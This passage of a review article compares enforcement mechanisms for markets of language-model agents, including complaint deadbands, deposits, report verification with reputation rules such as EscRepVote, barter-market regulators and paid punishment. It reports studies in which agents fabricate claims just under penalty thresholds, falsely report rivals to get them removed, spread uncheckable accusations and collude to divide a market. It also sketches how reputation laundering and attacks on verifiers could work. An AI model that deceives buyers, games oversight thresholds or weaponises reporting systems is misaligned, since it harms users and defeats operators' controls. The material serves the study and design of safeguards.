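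A platform could attach a message like SPARC's to every penalty. Amazon already does something similar for human sellers, some of whom can avoid deactivation by passing a five-question quiz on the defect policy. But a software merchant's owner controls its prompt and can filter the message out. The platform would then have to rely on steering buyers away from the merchant. How well CARP protects buyers in that case is unknown, because all the merchants in the welfare comparison had SPARC.

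### How much lying fits inside the deadband

A merchant that understands CARP can lie just enough to keep its complaint rate at the deadband. Suppose it reaches all its potential buyers, so that the harm equals its fabrication rate *f*. Ignoring sampling noise, its complaints reach the deadband when

*p*_det × *f* + *p*_false × (1 − *f*) = (1 + *m*) × *p*_false

Solving for *f* gives the most it can fabricate without a penalty:

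*f*\* = *m* × *p*_false / (*p*_det − *p*_false)

With a 90% detection rate and the same deadband as before, *f*\* is 0.025 / 0.85, or about 3%. Yang and colleagues report a harm of 2.3% from such a merchant. With weaker signals, the harm rose to 8.8% when only 30% of misled buyers complained, and to 12.5% when satisfied buyers complained by mistake 20% of the time. They conclude that the scheme degrades gradually and fails only when *p*_det gets close to (1 + *m*) × *p*_false, the point at which a merchant can fabricate everything.

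This calculation uses the detection rate before reputation lowers it. A merchant that stays within the deadband is never penalized, so its reputation climbs toward 1, where the detection rate is 4.6 times lower. Misled buyers then complain about 20% of the time, and *f*\* rises to about 17%, nearly six times the value calculated above. A steeper slope would not change this, because the penalty is zero within the deadband.

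If only 30% of misled buyers complain about a seller with a reputation of zero, about 6.5% complain about one with a perfect reputation. That is below the 7.5% deadband, so a top-rated seller could mislead every buyer without losing anything. To prevent this, the initial detection rate has to be above 4.6 × 7.5%, or about 35%. If false complaints rise to 20%, misled buyers would complain about a top-rated seller slightly less often than satisfied buyers do, so more lying would lower the seller's complaint rate.

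Real detection rates may well be this low. Hui and colleagues found that buyers rated only about 62% of purchases from new eBay sellers and were less inclined to share bad experiences than good ones. Buyers also have to notice a problem before they can report it, which is hard when the problem is a false claim such as "organic".

Yang and colleagues also told language models acting as merchants about the deadband, without giving its value, and instructed them to stay just under it. The models overshot it badly, with fabrication rates of 47–77%, and their reputations fell sharply. Yang and colleagues infer that the deadband is not a practical loophole. But these merchants harmed 24–35% of buyers, at least ten times the 2.3% harmed by a perfectly calculated strategy. Harm was similar under the moving average and the Beta score, but was 52–71% under CUSUM because merchants could keep selling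 between alarms. A more capable model could find the threshold by changing its claims gradually and watching its rating.

### When the platform can check claims

CARP is for claims that a platform cannot verify. Tang and colleagues describe a market where the platform could compare each tool's description with records of what the tool returned. They recommend showing those records to buyers. Complaints would then matter much less.

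The platform can also leave the checking to buyers. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, used GPT-4o for both sellers and buyers. Prices were fixed, and sellers earned $6 by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality and $4 by honestly selling a high-quality one. In half of the main comparison, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which was $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers challenge with probability *q*, a seller that backs a false claim of high quality with a deposit earns an average of 6 − 8*q* dollars, so honesty earns more when buyers challenge over a quarter of the time.

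With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented the product in an average of 45.8 transactions per run, about 13% of all sales. With deposits available, the average fell to 14.0, or 3%. Each condition had only five runs, and the ratings-only count varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 21.5. When the researchers told sellers that a price war was squeezing their margins, most of the difference disappeared (9.8 against 8.0). The simulation decided every challenge correctly, so an honest seller never lost its deposit.

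## Penalties for false accusations

In Lei and colleagues' market, a buyer who challenged an honest seller lost a dollar. Accusers have more to gain when they compete with the agents they accuse, because a false accusation may get a rival removed. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), language-model agents in three simulated environments could report each other for breaking the rules. When a single report was enough to remove an agent, bad agents reported their competitors, and in two of the environments good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

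### Marketers, chatbots and fishers

The social media environment has 16, 32 or 64 agents, each marketing a different product. Each agent writes one post per round, and 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best or abstain. An agent's reward is its number of votes, so removing a competitor frees up votes for everyone else. The rules come from Meta's advertising policies and forbid deceptive claims and discriminatory ads, among other things.

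The chatbot environment has the same numbers of agents. Each round, the program pairs them up and gives both members of a pair the same user request. Five simulated users vote on the answers, the winner earns one point, and a leaderboard shows the agents' records. The rules, based on OpenAI's policies, cover harmful content, privacy, helpfulness and accuracy. The last two are harder to judge.

In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake with 3,000 fish, and each can catch up to 100 per round. The remaining fish reproduce, adding at most 225 a round. Twenty agents fishing at the limit would empty the lake in two harvests, and four would do so in 13. If the stock falls below 100, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches, and every agent sees what the others caught.

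Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. To create bad agents without telling them to cheat, Ye and Steinhardt further trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. The good agents had the same amount of extra training on good advice and secure code.

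In other runs, the bad agents had one of three hostile prompts instead. The first instructed them to win at all costs but did not mention reporting. The second hinted that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the third explicitly instructed them to do so by filing reports. The good agents in these runs had a friendly prompt that included an instruction to report violations. The four kinds of bad agents and three environments made twelve settings, each with eight random seeds and up to 15 rounds per run.

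### Removing anyone who is reported

Under the simplest rule, one report removed its target for the rest of the run. In the social media and chatbot environments, a much larger share of the reports from badly trained agents were false, although their training had nothing to do with reporting. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition". The results were similar with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

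People abuse open reporting systems too. Google's *Transparency Report* states that over 6% of the videos reported through YouTube's public copyright form in the second half of 2023 were targeted by abusive requests. That was more than ten times the rate for its other copyright tools.

In the fishery, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, and the rule removed bad agents faster than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. A marketer gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, whereas a fisher gains most from the removal of those who overfish. But removing any fisher leaves more fish for the others, so fishers should also have gained from false reports, though less than marketers. The fishers' catches were public, which may also have helped, since agents could see who was taking too much. When bad agents were prompted to win at all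 costs, they filed many false reports in the fishery too, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt used another model, GPT-5 mini, to judge each agent's conduct and so decide which reports were false. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, found that GPT-5 mini had missed 20–24% of the rule-breakers. In the fishery, GPT-5.4 found violations by 81 of the 218 agents that GPT-5 mini had cleared. Ye and Steinhardt note that these misses make their violation rates conservative. The misses also mean some reports they counted as false may have been accurate.

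### Checking reports and removing false accusers

Under the next rule, Checked, a verifier examines each report before anyone is removed. The verifier is Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a hundredth the size of the agents' model. It reads the reporter's reason and the accused agent's actions in the last three rounds, then answers 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if uncertain, and 0 otherwise. The accused agent is removed only if the answer is 1.

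Checking every report takes computing time, and a liar whose report fails can try again next round. Each attempt is another chance for the verifier to confirm a false report by mistake. If it wrongly confirmed one false report in ten, an innocent agent would have a 65% chance of being removed after ten false reports.

Backfire adds a penalty for accusers by removing any agent whose report the verifier rejects. This stops persistent liars quickly, but it also removes an honest agent the first time either the agent or the verifier makes a mistake. Honest agents who report more often are therefore more likely to be removed. If the verifier rejected one accurate report in ten, an honest agent that filed ten reports would have a 65% chance of removal, while one that never reported anything would be safe.

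All the rules treat a report as valid only if the verifier answers 1, so Backfire apparently removes reporters even when the verifier is uncertain. An operator could avoid some of these false positives by removing neither agent in those cases.

Ye and Steinhardt write that Backfire deters agents from flooding the system with reports. However, the agents' instructions mentioned only that a report might get its target banned, not that reporters could be penalized, and the program never revealed to them whose reports the verifier had rejected. Agents did see a list of banned agents and could have guessed why they were banned, but Backfire probably worked mainly by removing false accusers.

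### Weighting reports by the reporter's record

RepVote uses a reporter's record to decide how much attention its reports should get. Each agent has a reputation based on *v*, the number of its reports that the verifier confirmed, and *f*, the number it rejected:

RepVote reputation = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *f*)

This is Jøsang and Ismail's Beta score with a prior that favors trust more. With α at 2 and β at 1, a newcomer starts at 2/3. The Washington Post's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news* describes a similar idea at Facebook, which began scoring users from zero to one after some falsely reported items as untrue.

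When an agent files a report, the program adds that agent's reputation to a suspicion total for the accused. Once the total reaches a threshold θ, also set at 2/3, the verifier checks the accused agent. Each agent whose report contributed to the total then gets a valid or false report on its record, and the total resets to zero.

A reporter's reputation therefore only determines how easily it can trigger a check, and no agent is removed unless the verifier agrees. Limiting checks this way still protects innocent agents, because each check is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake. With the 10% error rate above, reducing the number of checks on an innocent agent from ten to three would lower its chance of removal from 65% to 27%.

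RepVote has a loophole, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. An agent can offset false reports with accurate ones, and at two accurate reports for every false one, its reputation never falls below the threshold. One remedy is to count each false report *k* times:

Asymmetric reputation = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *k* × *f*)

EscRepVote goes further by making each false report count more than the last. The first counts *k* times, the second 2*k* times, the third 3*k* times, and so on:

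EscRepVote reputation = (α + *v*) / (α + β + *v* + *k* × *f*(*f* + 1)/2)

Suppose a reporter has filed four valid reports and two false ones, and *k* is 3. Its reputation is 6/9, or 0.67, under RepVote, the same as its starting value. It is 6/13, or 0.46, under the asymmetric formula and 6/16, or 0.38, under EscRepVote. The reporter can still trigger a check by itself only under RepVote.

The table shows how many valid reports an agent needs to keep its reputation at 2/3.

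| False reports | RepVote | Asymmetric, *k* = 3 | EscRepVote, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An agent that files 100 reports and stays at or above 2/3 throughout can include up to 33 false ones under RepVote, 14 under the asymmetric formula and 5 under EscRepVote.

### What escalation does to honest reporters

Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote, the reputation of any agent with a steady share of false reports eventually falls to zero. This closes the loophole for liars, but it also penalizes honest agents that sometimes make mistakes. A reporter that is right 90% of the time has a reputation of 0.67 after 20 reports, 0.51 after 50, 0.36 after 100 and 0.22 after 200. At 0.22, its reports carry about as much weight as those of an agent that has filed six reports and lied in three. This probably matters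 little in runs of 15 rounds, but it would matter on a platform where agents report each other for years.

The operator can prevent the decline by ignoring old reports. According to Discourse's *Managing user reputation and flag priorities*, the forum software gives more weight to flags from users with accurate records but considers only each user's last 100 flags. Under EscRepVote with *k* = 3, a window of 100 would still leave the reporter in the example at about 0.36, while a window of 20 would keep it near 0.67. A penalty that escalates faster therefore needs a shorter window.

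Suspicion builds up over several reports, but the verifier sees only the last three rounds. If reporters with low reputations take five rounds to push an agent's total over the threshold, the original violation may no longer be visible. The verifier would then reject accurate reports and lower the reporters' reputations further. An operator could avoid this by saving the evidence from the round in which reporters filed each report.

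### How the rules compared

To compare the rules, Ye and Steinhardt tracked over the rounds the true positive rate (the share of rule-breakers removed so far) and the false positive rate (the share of compliant agents removed so far). Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives a curve for each rule, which would follow the diagonal if the rule removed agents at random. The normalised AUC (area under the curve) is the area under the rule's curve divided by the area under the diagonal, up to the same false positive rate.

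A score of 1 means the rule did no better than chance, and a score below 1 means it tended to remove compliant agents. When the curve is a straight line, the score is the percentage of rule-breakers removed divided by the percentage of compliant agents removed, so a rule that removes 60% of rule-breakers and 20% of compliant agents scores 3.

| Environment | Bad agents | Any report | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
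|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Badly trained | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| | Abuse hinted at | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Badly trained | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| | Abuse hinted at | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
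| | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Badly trained | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| | Abuse hinted at | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Backfire came first in five of the six settings where the prompt suggested or ordered abuse. Bad agents in these settings file so many false reports that Backfire soon removes them. But Backfire scored 0.72 with badly trained chatbots, the lowest result in the table and worse than removing agents at random. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to honest mistakes by good agents and errors by the verifier, which cause false positives even when bad agents rarely lie.

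The chatbot environment may have made this worse. Good chatbots had overlooked obvious violations in early trials, so the researchers added a line to every agent's prompt reminding it to consider whether its last opponent had broken a rule. Backfire has more chances to remove honest agents when they file more reports.

The scoring may also be unfair to Backfire. An agent counts as compliant if GPT-5 mini finds no violation during the run, however the agent was trained. GPT-5 mini flagged 275 of 896 sampled marketing agents. If half of the sample was badly trained, as in the simulations, at least 173 badly trained agents counted as compliant. Removing one of them for lying about a competitor could therefore count as a false positive.

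EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. It is the safer choice for an operator who does not know how much abuse to expect. It used less verifier computation than Checked in eight settings, although the difference ranged from 37% less to 71% more. Its weakness is that a false report never removes the agent that filed it, so a liar that obeys all the other rules can stay in the market.

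The scores don't measure how much misconduct a rule prevents. A rule that removes 6% of rule-breakers and 1% of compliant agents scores about 6, even though nearly all the rule-breakers are still active. The scores also vary considerably by chance. In another test, Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote with the same settings on only four seeds, and it scored 3.40 with badly trained marketers instead of 2.76. Many of the gaps between rules in the table are smaller than this difference of 0.64.

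### Choosing the starting reputation, threshold and *k*

Ye and Steinhardt chose the starting values so that, under RepVote, one false report lowers a newcomer's reputation from 2/3 to 1/2 but leaves it able to recover. Under EscRepVote with *k* = 3, the same report lowers it to 1/3, and the agent needs six valid reports to return to 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt also set the threshold equal to the starting reputation so that a newcomer's first report is enough to trigger a check. This lets the system respond in early rounds, but an honest newcomer loses the ability to trigger a check alone after one mistake.

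An operator could be more lenient by lowering the threshold to 0.5 and setting α to 20 and β to 10, which keeps the starting reputation the same but makes it change more slowly. A newcomer could then make two mistakes and still trigger a check with its next report. But a new liar could trigger three checks by itself instead of one. If the verifier wrongly confirmed one false report in ten, the liar's chance of getting an innocent target removed would rise from 10% to 27%.

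Ye and Steinhardt compared *k* values of 1, 3, 5 and 7 in nine settings. A value of 3 did best in six of them, and 1 was never best. But the advantage of 3 over 1 was less than 0.3 in six of the nine settings, which is small given how much scores vary between seeds. In the setting with chatbots told to win, the scores for the four values were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64, respectively. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the peaks at higher values to chance, which could also explain some of the results that favour 3. The experiment gives an operator little reason to prefer 3 to 5, so it makes more sense to choose *k* based on how often honest reporters make mistakes.

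All of these calculations assume that the verifier's errors are random. A clever liar could cause them deliberately, since the verifier reads the reason the reporter gives. Confirming a false report removes an innocent agent and raises the liar's reputation. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not test attacks on the verifier. They also made each agent either good or bad from the start, so the runs did not include an agent that builds up a good reporting record to use against a rival later. Under EscRepVote, such an agent would need 90 valid reports to file five false ones without falling below the threshold, which is hardly possible in 15 rounds but easy on a busy platform.

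### Milder penalties for bad reports

Backfire punishes a bad report as severely as a serious violation. Platforms for human users often stop processing the reporter's submissions for a while instead. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to do this, after a warning, when someone frequently submits clearly unfounded notices. The reporter loses only the ability to report, so a mistaken penalty does less damage than it would under Backfire.

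Even a short ban needs a sensible threshold. Stack Internal, a question-and-answer service for companies, bans users from flagging for up to seven days if they raised at least ten flags in the past week and moderators declined at least a quarter of them. A user who is right 90% of the time and raises 12 flags a week would be banned about one week in nine. In *tweak the math for the new flag ban system a little*, a 2016 discussion of a similar rule, one user argued that three bad flags out of 12 was too few for a ban. Another replied that bans were rare and lasted only a few days.

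The penalty for the accused can also affect how reliable reports are. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models offenders who can commit several offences and witnesses who may face retaliation. If a court convicts people because they probably committed at least one offence, without deciding which, severe punishment can make witness reports uninformative and offences frequent. Reducing the punishment can then improve deterrence. If the court judges each accusation separately, reports are informative and offences infrequent even when punishment is severe. RepVote adds up reports about different incidents, but only to decide when to check an agent. An operator that removed agents based on the suspicion total without checking them would be closer to the case Pei and Strulovici warn about.

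A deposit gives the operator finer control over the penalty for false reports. In *Breaking the Secret* (2026), a paper on collusion among robots and other embodied agents, a reporter puts down a deposit and loses it if the report proves invalid. If the report is valid, the reporter receives a reward paid for by the agents it exposed.

Suppose removing a rival is worth 20 credits to a liar, and the verifier is wrong about one report in ten, whether the report is true or false. Without a reward, a false report gains the liar 2 credits on average, so a deposit of more than about 2.2 credits would make lying unprofitable. But honest reporters would sometimes lose their deposits too, and would need a small reward to make reporting worthwhile. A deposit of 2.3 credits and a reward of 0.3 would deter liars and still make honest reporting worthwhile. An honest reporter would then lose 2.3 credits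 when the verifier made a mistake, a little over half the profit from one honest job in the spreadsheet market.

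## Seven enforcement rules in a barter market, and punishment that agents pay for

An accuser loses a deposit only when its report fails, but some systems charge agents for every punishment they impose, even a deserved one. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested such a rule in a simulated barter market, along with six other rules and a market with no rule. The market where agents paid to punish finished last, 43% below the one with no rule, and was far behind even before any committed cheats arrived.

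### The barter market

Eighteen agents, all running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, each produce one of three goods. A unit costs its producer 1 point of utility and is worth 3 points to an agent that consumes it, but agents gain nothing from consuming their own good. There is no money, so they swap goods with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that makes two units, swaps them for one unit of each of the other goods and consumes both gains

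2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = +4

Each further unit it makes and swaps one for one adds another 2.

An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. An agent that cheats keeps its own unit, which is worth up to 3 points if the agent finds another partner in the same round. A single leftover unit spoils before the next round.

The prompt gave agents only one goal, to maximise their own utility. Even without a formal rule, they could see how each partner had treated them before, and they could broadcast warnings.

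For the first 50 rounds, the market contained only these 18 agents. Ng and Shen then added scripted defectors that never delivered: four in round 51, four in round 101 and eight in round 151. By the end, 16 of the 34 agents were defectors.

### Settings and results

The utility figures below are averages per honest agent, added up over the rounds. They leave out the defectors' payoffs.

| Rule | Settings | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
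|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade, free of charge | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Choice of neighbours | Agents can cut links and request new ones, using public reputation scores | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Central regulator | A warning, fines of 2, 4 and 6, then suspension for three rounds | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| No rule | Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | A party that breaches pays the victim 6 | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
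| Reputation score | λ = 0.9, starting at 1 | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Court | Filing fee of 1; penalty of 5, with 3 to the victim; extra fine of 2 for a false complaint | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | Spending 1 takes 3 from the target | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The regulator acts if an agent cheats in more than 40% of its trades over five rounds, or cheats the same partner three times in that period. It also acts if an agent completes fewer than two trades in five rounds or halves its production for three rounds. The last two triggers could penalise an honest agent that can't find anyone it trusts. The smallest fine, 2, only cancels the profit on one unit. A suspended agent loses about 19 points at the average earnings in the first 50 rounds, so most of the deterrence has to come from suspension. The regulator did not reduce honest agents' earnings when the market had only honest agents,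 and in the last 50 rounds it put them 36 points ahead of the market without a rule.

The reputation score starts at a perfect 1, so a newly arrived defector scores at least as high as any honest agent and falls below 0.5 only after cheating in seven trades. The score also repeats what agents already knew about their own partners.

Under the contract rule, agents left about 30% of the 4,817 proposed contracts unsigned and breached 708 of the 3,330 that came due. Ng and Shen blame the extra steps and the agents' fear of the penalty. The penalty was also the same for contracts of any size, so an agent that withheld three units could gain up to 9 points and lose 6. Even so, contracts did slightly better than no rule in the last 50 rounds, when defectors were most common.

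Counting trades is a poor way to judge a rule. Ng and Shen also argue that higher trade volume goes with higher utility, but the market without a rule had 12,563 trades and the one with mediation had 8,330.

Ng and Shen ran each rule only once. In a later test, they replaced the scripted defectors in the mediated market with language-model saboteurs, and the first, crude version of these saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14%. They think the saboteurs gave honest agents more opportunities to trade, but chance could also have produced a change of that size. Four of the seven rules finished within 12% of the market without a rule, so their ranking means little. The results for mediation (29% above that market), the court (30% below) and paid punishment (43% below) are harder to attribute to chance.

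### Losses before any defectors arrived

Ng and Shen explain the poor result for paid punishment as a second-order free-rider problem. Every honest agent benefits when someone punishes a cheat, but only the punisher pays, so each agent leaves the job to others. That would make the rule useless but not harmful, because a market where nobody punishes is the same as a market without a rule. The market without a rule earned 318 in the first 50 rounds, while the market with paid punishment earned 189.

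Repeated over four periods of 50 rounds, this early gap of 129 points would total 516, nearly all of the final gap of 524. The defectors therefore did about as much damage in one market as in the other, and the rule itself, or something that accompanied it, caused nearly all of the gap.

The early gap may have arisen because agents punished each other a lot. If every agent spends an average of *s* points per round on punishment, it also loses an average of 3*s* to punishment by others, for a total loss of 4*s*. The early gap was about 2.6 points per agent per round, so each agent would have had to spend about 0.65 points per round to produce it. Ng and Shen do not report how often agents punished each other.

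The same explanation does not work for the court, which trailed by 112 points in the first 50 rounds. A justified complaint costs the agents 3 points in total, since the accuser pays 1, the offender pays 5 and the victim receives 3. A false complaint also costs 3. Fees and fines could explain the gap only if the 18 agents filed about 13 complaints per round, but Ng and Shen report that the fees discouraged filing. The court must have reduced trade in some other way, unless this was an unlucky run.

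The prompts may partly explain this, because each rule added text and new actions to what the agents read, and language models can react strongly to such changes. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran social-dilemma experiments on twelve open-weight models and found that listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. An operator can check for this effect by testing a new rule among honest agents before relying on it, and by logging how often they use it.

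### Mediation instead of punishment

A mediator is a program that prevents cheating within a trade, so there is nothing to punish afterwards. In the barter market, agents proposed designs for the mediator and voted on them. If both sides delegate a trade to the mediator, it exchanges the goods and neither side can hold anything back. If only one side delegates, the mediator can cancel the trade.

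A one-round prisoner's dilemma shows why self-interested agents would accept this. Two players get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Now suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the other player does not delegate, the mediator defects, so delegating gives the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and is sometimes better.

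*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with six language models in four social dilemmas, running each combination of players three times. Payoffs were rescaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. Without any mechanism, the models averaged 0.07. Repeated play with the same partners raised the average to 0.59, mediation to 0.70 and contracts to 0.80. When players changed partners each round but could see records of past behaviour, the average was only 0.32. It was 0.23 when the records also covered what partners' earlier partners had done. In Clark and colleagues' theory, this extra context makes cooperation easier. It did not help here, though the difference between 0.32 and 0.23 is well within the margin of error.

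Contracts did better than mediation in these games but much worse than mediation in the barter market. In Tewolde and colleagues' design, the players design a contract's payments for the game, vote once on the contract, and then accept or reject it. In the barter market, agents had to negotiate a new contract for every deal, while mediation took a single action.

The prompt also helped mediation by calling delegation an agent's "strongest tool against defection" and advising agents to use it with partners who had cheated before. Agents delegated 58% of trades, and none of the remaining trades ended in defection.

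The most effective saboteurs lowered honest agents' utility from 1556 to 1350. They sent private messages that cited a real trade and then added an accusation nobody could check, such as a claim that a regular partner was saving its best deals for someone else. In rounds 51–100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%. The market with mediation still did better than the one without a rule, but Ng and Shen tested the latter only against scripted defectors, so the results don't show how much mediation protected honest agents from the saboteurs.

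A mediator must also be able to carry out both sides of the deal, which is easy when a platform can hold the goods or money. In the spreadsheet market, the platform could hold the buyer's 10 credits, but someone would still have to check whether the seller had cleaned the file.

### Which models pay to enforce cooperation

Economists usually use a public goods game to study punishment that players pay for. Players put tokens into a shared pot, the experimenter multiplies the total, and everyone gets an equal share regardless of what they put in. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their tokens.

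In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to a pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Agents had another 20 tokens that they could keep or, in the group with sanctions, spend on rewarding or punishing others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

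When all seven agents are in one group, a free-rider gains about 15.4 by keeping all 20 tokens. If each of the other six spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18, which is enough to deter it. Each of the six would gain about 4.6 a round if the free-rider started contributing in full. Punishment therefore benefits the group, though every member would prefer the others to pay for it.

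| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (an earlier experiment) | 93% | 18.3 | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |
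| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The human figure for group choice comes from the final periods. The o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini results each come from a single run, and the other model results are averages over five runs.

The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed less than the other models, and three of the five versions chose the group with sanctions less than half the time. Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make agents more likely to free-ride. This difference between reasoning models and others may no longer hold, since Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models nearly always defected when no mechanism was in place, whether or not they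 reasoned first.

Punishment lowered the agents' average payoff. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 + 0.6 × the average contribution. GPT-4o, which almost never punished, earned the amount this formula gives. Llama contributed five tokens more than GPT-4o but earned less, because punishment destroyed over four tokens per agent per round. The high-effort o3-mini agents earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

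Other models differ in the same way. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a review, describes one experiment in which Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher than when they could not punish, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

Agents that write their own rules may avoid paid punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents discussed and proposed rules in 30 runs across three environments. They often suggested penalties, but always wanted an administrator or the simulation to impose them. None of the runs produced a rule under which agents paid to punish each other.

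### Punishing those who contribute

Letting players pay to punish each other works well in some human experiments. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compares language models with the human players in experiments by Fehr and Gächter and by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. Those players contributed about 3 of their 20 tokens in the final round without punishment and about 15 with it.

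Teo ran a similar game on six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, with four players, ten rounds and the same 1:3 price. Punishment slightly reduced final contributions at every size.

| Model size (parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
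| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

At three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment. This pattern, called antisocial punishment, gives agents a reason to contribute less, and a larger penalty would strengthen that incentive. At the largest size, agents punished low contributors instead, but contributions did not rise either.

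Herrmann and colleagues found antisocial punishment among people too, and it varied between societies. Human free-riders may be retaliating against the cooperators who punished them. Retaliation does not seem to explain the models' behaviour, since being punished in one round hardly predicted punishing others in the next. In the 1.5-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models, high contributors already received more punishment in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to retaliate against.

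Teo warns that the targeting results changed a lot with the wording of the prompt. The program also counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so agents may have punished more than was recorded. The models are small by current standards, and the targeting result reversed in the largest one, so it isn't safe to assume that newer models punish the wrong agents.

Punishment can support cooperation among language-model agents when their instructions tell them whom to punish and how to respond to being punished. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, simulated groups that split restaurant bills, where ordering an expensive meal counts as defection. Some agents were told to punish defectors, and others to defect until punished and cooperate from then on. Agents could also copy the strategies of more successful ones. Cooperation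 spread, in line with an older mathematical model. Because the researchers wrote both behaviors into the prompts, the experiment does not show that a model would choose to punish, or that a penalty would deter one, without such instructions.

Instructions can also have the opposite effect. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost everyone cheated, and agents punished those who punished cheating.

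### A regulator for colluding sellers

If the operator imposes penalties, no agent has to pay for them or choose a target. The central regulator in the barter market was adapted from one that Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues designed in *Institutional AI* (2026) to stop language-model firms from dividing a market between them.

Two firms each make two products and choose how much of each to produce. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity of it produced. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If they compete, both firms sell both products, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only the product it makes more cheaply and leaves the other to its rival, the price can rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about 356 more per round, at the customers'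 expense.

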